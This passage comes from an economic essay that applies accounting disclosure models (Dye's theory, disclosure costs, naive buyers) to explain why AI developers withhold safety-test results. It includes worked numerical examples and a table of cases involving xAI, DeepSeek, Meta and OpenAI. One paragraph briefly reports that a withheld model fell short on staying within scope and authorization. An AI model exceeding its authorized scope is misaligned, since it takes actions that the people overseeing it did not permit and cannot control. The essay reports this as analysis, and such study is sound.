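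Proof that a developer ran a safety test forces it to publish the result only if buyers had been unsure whether it ran the test, as in Dye's model. If the developer stayed silent because of disclosure costs or naive buyers, buyers already knew about the test, so they learn nothing from the proof.

### When the causes combine

Real markets could easily contain more than one of these causes. Suppose q is 75 per cent and half of buyers are naive. The other half allow for untested developers correctly, so the threshold solves

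t = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (12.5 + 0.00375t²) / (0.25 + 0.0075t).

The fraction is the true average of the silent group. The solution is t = 41.9. Developers then hide about 31 results per 100 developers, compared with 25 when q is 75 per cent and no buyer is naive. Buyers pay 41.9 for silent models that are worth 33.8 on average.

Both exceptions raise the threshold, but their effects overlap. Either one alone gives a threshold of 33.3, and together they give 41.9, much less than the sum. A campaign that taught every buyer to distrust silence would therefore lower the threshold only from 41.9 to 33.3, and developers would still hide a third of their results.

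Adding a disclosure cost of 16.7 raises the threshold to 60.3, so developers would hide even some above-average results.

### How accounting researchers separate the causes

Accounting researchers face a similar problem when a company's managers don't publish an earnings forecast. Their advantage is that the company later reports its actual earnings, whether or not it made a forecast.

Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimated that managers faced a disclosure friction 35 per cent of the time, which in their model means having no information to disclose. Managers who had information withheld it 17 per cent of the time. Out of 100 chances to publish a forecast, managers would have nothing to publish in 35 and would withhold information in 11, so they were hiding information in about 24 per cent of their silences. Withholding raised investors'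 uncertainty about earnings by only 3 per cent.

These figures come from structural estimation. Researchers write down a model of how people decide, calculate what data it would produce for different values of its unknowns, and pick the values that best match the real data. *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research* (Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic, 2022) explains how this works for forecasts. In each period, a manager either has information or does not, and tends to stay in the same state in the next. A manager with information weighs the effect on the share price against a fixed benefit or cost of publishing and a random influence that investors cannot see.

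The balance of good and bad news in managers' published forecasts shows how much they care about the share price. If they ignored it, they would publish good and bad surprises equally often. The more they care, the more their published forecasts lean towards good news.

If q is 65 per cent and scores are evenly spread, Dye's theory alone predicts that informed developers would hide 37 per cent of their results, more than twice the estimate for managers. The comparison is rough because earnings are not evenly spread, but it suggests that managers often publish for reasons other than the current share price. The estimates also imply that concern for the share price reduced withholding by a third, because investors became more sceptical of silence.

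If a developer's ability to produce a result persists from year to year, buyers should punish it more for stopping publication than for never starting. Suppose a developer that ran a test last year has a 95 per cent chance of running it this year, and one that did not has a 10 per cent chance. If the developer published last year, buyers now put q at 95 per cent and pay 18.3 if it is silent this year. If it was also silent last year, when buyers put q at 50 per cent, they now put q at about 35 per cent and pay 44.7. If the silence came instead from a fixed disclosure cost that buyers know, they would pay the same in both cases.

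Disclosure costs are easier to measure than q. Let p be the share of developers that publish, A their average score, m the average score of all developers, and t the lowest published score. The average score of the silent group must then be (m − pA)/(1 − p), and the cost is

c = t − (m − pA)/(1 − p).

In the Dye example, p is 50 per cent and A is 66.7, so the silent group averages 33.3 and the formula correctly gives a cost of zero. In the cost example, p is 66.7 per cent, the silent group averages 16.7, and the formula gives a cost of 16.7. Researchers can use the formula without knowing how the scores are distributed, but they need the distribution to work out q exactly. Without it, they could conclude only that q was at least 50 per cent in the Dye example.

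This method gives the wrong cost when buyers are naive, because it assumes that they value silence correctly. Naive buyers lead to the same published scores as a disclosure cost of 16.7, so the formula gives 16.7 even when publishing is free. Only the price buyers actually pay when a developer stays silent would reveal the error.

The method finds few large disclosure costs when applied to companies. *A Back-of-the-Envelope Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs* (Liu-Watts, 2016) found a positive cost for about two in ten firms that made at least one forecast. For the median firm in this group, the cost was about 2 per cent of its assets. The later version, *A simple structural estimator of disclosure costs* (Cheynel and Liu-Watts, 2020), found higher costs where firms faced more competition, which fits the idea that firms fear helping rivals. Firms with higher estimated costs also disclosed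 less afterwards.

Researchers can sometimes identify the cause without an estimate. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, point to managers who refuse to answer a specific question about a sum of money or a location during a call with investors. They presumably know the answer, so a disclosure cost is the natural explanation. The cause is less clear in clinical trials. One analysis the paper cites found that the results of 30 per cent of 400 trials were still undisclosed four years after the trials had finished.

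Banerjee and colleagues also show that overpricing is weaker evidence of naivety in a stock market than in the simple model. The investors in their market dislike risk, have private information, and trade with people who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. If a company is silent because disclosure is costly, its shares tend to sell for less than they are worth. If investors are unsure whether the company has any information, its shares can sell for more than they are worth, because anyone who bets against it risks discovering that it was hiding nothing and is doing very well. Overpriced shares in a silent developer would therefore not prove that its shareholders were naive. This matters less for a developer's customers, who buy a service and cannot bet against it.

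### What the same work would need for AI

AI has no equivalent of the earnings report that eventually reveals what silent managers could have known. Researchers would instead need outside tests of models whose developers published nothing, with the same evaluation run on the version of each model that was on sale at the time. For models without public weights, they would need the developer's cooperation.

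They would also need many more results. Simulations by Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that estimates of disclosure costs are close to the true values with samples of 200 or more. A survey of 13 companies is far too small, and pooling different evaluations would help only if researchers could put the scores on a common scale. Because the cost formula relies on the lowest published score, one system card that reports an unusually low score could also distort the estimate.

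Researchers could measure q only if they knew when developers ran their tests. To detect naive buyers, they would need to observe how customers or investors responded to silence, ideally by comparing otherwise similar models with and without a published result.

Some price data now exist because Anthropic's shares trade publicly. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the shares fell below their IPO price on the day Axios reported staff warnings about unreleased models. A fall on one day could have had many causes. Even a long series of share prices would reflect revenue, competition and expected regulation as well as safety, and would be weak evidence of what customers think.

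### A count of 857 releases

Each theory would have to explain why developers publish so few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found a published safety result for only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a developer had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

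If buyers' naivety were the only reason for silence, developers would still publish at least half of their results, so it cannot explain a publication rate of 3.6 per cent unless most of the models were never tested. A disclosure cost could explain the rate on its own only if it were about 48 points, just below the level at which nobody publishes. Dye's theory could fit the rate if developers had tested only about 7 per cent of the models, or about 61 releases, and hidden roughly half of the results.

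The rate of 7 per cent is less surprising given that many of these releases were minor. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that 116 were research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A developer may test its main model and assume that a smaller version is no more dangerous. A rate this low would be much more surprising for the companies' most capable models, but SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released an advanced text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

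### The tests applied to known cases

Without prices or later measurements, nobody can check whether buyers overpaid when developers stayed silent, or whether prices jumped at a threshold. The remaining test is whether a developer publishes once outsiders have reason to believe it has a result.

| Kind of silence | Case | Did outsiders have reason to believe a result existed? | Did the developer then publish it? | What this favours |
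|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | Grok 4 at launch | Yes, from an adviser to xAI | Some results, a month later | Dye-style uncertainty, weakly |
| No report | DeepSeek's frontier-risk evaluation | Yes, from unnamed sources | Not by June 2026 | A disclosure cost or indifferent buyers |
| Test missing from a report | Grok 4.1, AI research | No | No | Dye-style uncertainty |
| Test missing from a report | GPT-5.5, human uplift trial | No | No | Dye-style uncertainty, probably with no trial |
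| Bare result | Llama 4, cyberattacks and weapons | Yes, from Meta | No figures | A disclosure cost or naive buyers |

Neither the Grok 4 nor the DeepSeek case is strong evidence, because xAI may not have had its results at launch and DeepSeek never confirmed its evaluation.

A more recent case is an exception to the usual pattern of withholding bad news. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems said that the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the Wall Street Journal had reported the decision first, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. OpenAI was also not selling the model, so the bad news could not lower its price, and admitting it may have made customers more confident in the models it did release. The quoted statement gave no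 scores, so it is a bare result, though an unfavourable one.

### The main objection to each exception

Dye's theory doesn't easily explain why some developers admit to testing but withhold the results, as Meta did with Llama 4. Arab 48 reports that DeepSeek also says, in a general document about its models, that it runs safety evaluations and has testers attack the models. If buyers believe such a statement, they should assume that any results the developer still withholds are as bad as possible.

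But a general statement leaves buyers unsure whether the developer ran a particular test. Suppose a developer says that it evaluates "dangerous capabilities", and buyers think there is a 40 per cent chance that this included a test of AI research. The developer can then hide any score below 43.6 on that test. Dye's theory therefore still applies when a developer admits to testing only in vague terms, but it fails when the developer names the test and the model, as Meta did.

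The problem with disclosure costs as an explanation is that a short summary costs a large developer very little to publish. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page of safety results, which it updates between launches. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* lists its four sections: harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and how the model ranks conflicting instructions. But the page did not include results on biological weapons or cyberattacks, so it isn't evidence about the legal or political consequences of publishing a bad result in those areas. The low disclosure costs that Liu-Watts found for most companies don't settle the question either, because an earnings forecast doesn't tell an attacker which product to use, as a safety result might.

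Naivety seems unlikely to explain partial disclosure to large customers and governments, which employ people who know what a missing test might mean. If naive buyers provide only 20 per cent of a developer's income, the developer hides only scores below 16.7.

However, large customers that get the results privately no longer affect the decision to publish, because they pay the same either way. In the example, if all the sceptical buyers got the results privately, only the naive fifth would affect the decision, and the threshold would rise from 16.7 to 50. Naivety among small customers could therefore influence whether the developer publishes, even if they provide little of its income.

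### Indifferent buyers and unverifiable results

Buyers' indifference to safety could explain much of the silence even if the disclosure cost is small. If buyers give safety 5 per cent of its full weight when deciding what to pay, a cost of only 2.4 points leads developers to withhold 96 per cent of results. That would match the disclosure rate among the 857 Chinese releases even if developers had tested every one of them. However, the match is weak support for this explanation, because some combination of weight and cost would fit almost any disclosure rate.

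Indifference also explains some differences between companies better than the standard exceptions do. A developer whose customers mainly want a cheap model they can run themselves has little reason to publish safety results, while one that sells to banks or needs cautious investors has more reason to. But indifference does not explain why a developer reports four dangers and leaves out a fifth, unless its customers care about only some dangers. DeepSeek's rapid growth is consistent with indifference but does not prove it.

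Another possible explanation is that outsiders cannot check the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, argues that outsiders cannot confirm a safety claim if they have only brief access to a model and cannot look inside it. It cites an argument that limited access also makes testers miss more dangers. A developer with a good score then gains less from publishing it, because sceptical buyers don't fully believe it.

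*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI companies can gain more from seeming trustworthy than from giving users something they can verify. This argument is about AI answers that users could check, so it applies to safety reports only by analogy. If the analogy holds, safety reports would contain a lot of reassuring language and few figures.

Unverifiable results probably explain the quality of disclosure better than they explain silence. Three of the four companies that published risk evaluations in the 2025 transparency index did not release enough information for outsiders to repeat them. If doubts about verification were enough to keep developers silent, those three would have had little reason to publish. Such doubts may instead let a developer gain almost as much from a vague statement as from a careful report.

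### The likeliest cause of each kind of silence

When a developer publishes no report, the most likely reason depends on the model. For minor releases, Dye-style uncertainty is the best explanation, with moderate confidence, because developers often have no separate result for them and outsiders cannot tell when they do. For the most capable models of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the best explanation is that few buyers pay for safety, so even a small disclosure cost keeps the developer silent. Confidence in this second explanation is low because nobody has measured how much these companies' customers care about safety, and because disclosure may do DeepSeek serious political harm that Mistral does not face.

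Dye-style uncertainty also best explains a **missing test** in an otherwise detailed report, since adding a line takes little effort and readers rarely know which tests the developer ran. Confidence in this explanation is moderate for expensive evaluations such as human uplift trials, where the developer probably has no result. It is low for cheap benchmarks, especially if the developer reported the same benchmark for its previous model. A bad score is then a more natural explanation than a skipped test, and the developer may be relying on readers not to notice the gap.

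For a **bare result**, Dye-style uncertainty is almost certainly not the main cause, because the developer has said that it ran the test. Naive readers are a slightly better explanation than disclosure costs, since a figure is no longer than a reassurance and "we tested for this" may satisfy someone who doesn't ask what the test found. This ranking is low-confidence, because publishing even one figure can lead to a lawsuit or a political dispute. Large customers could help settle the question by asking for the figure under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer shares it privately, disclosure costs were probably the reason it didn't publish the figure. If it still refuses, it more likely has a result that would put off anyone who saw it.
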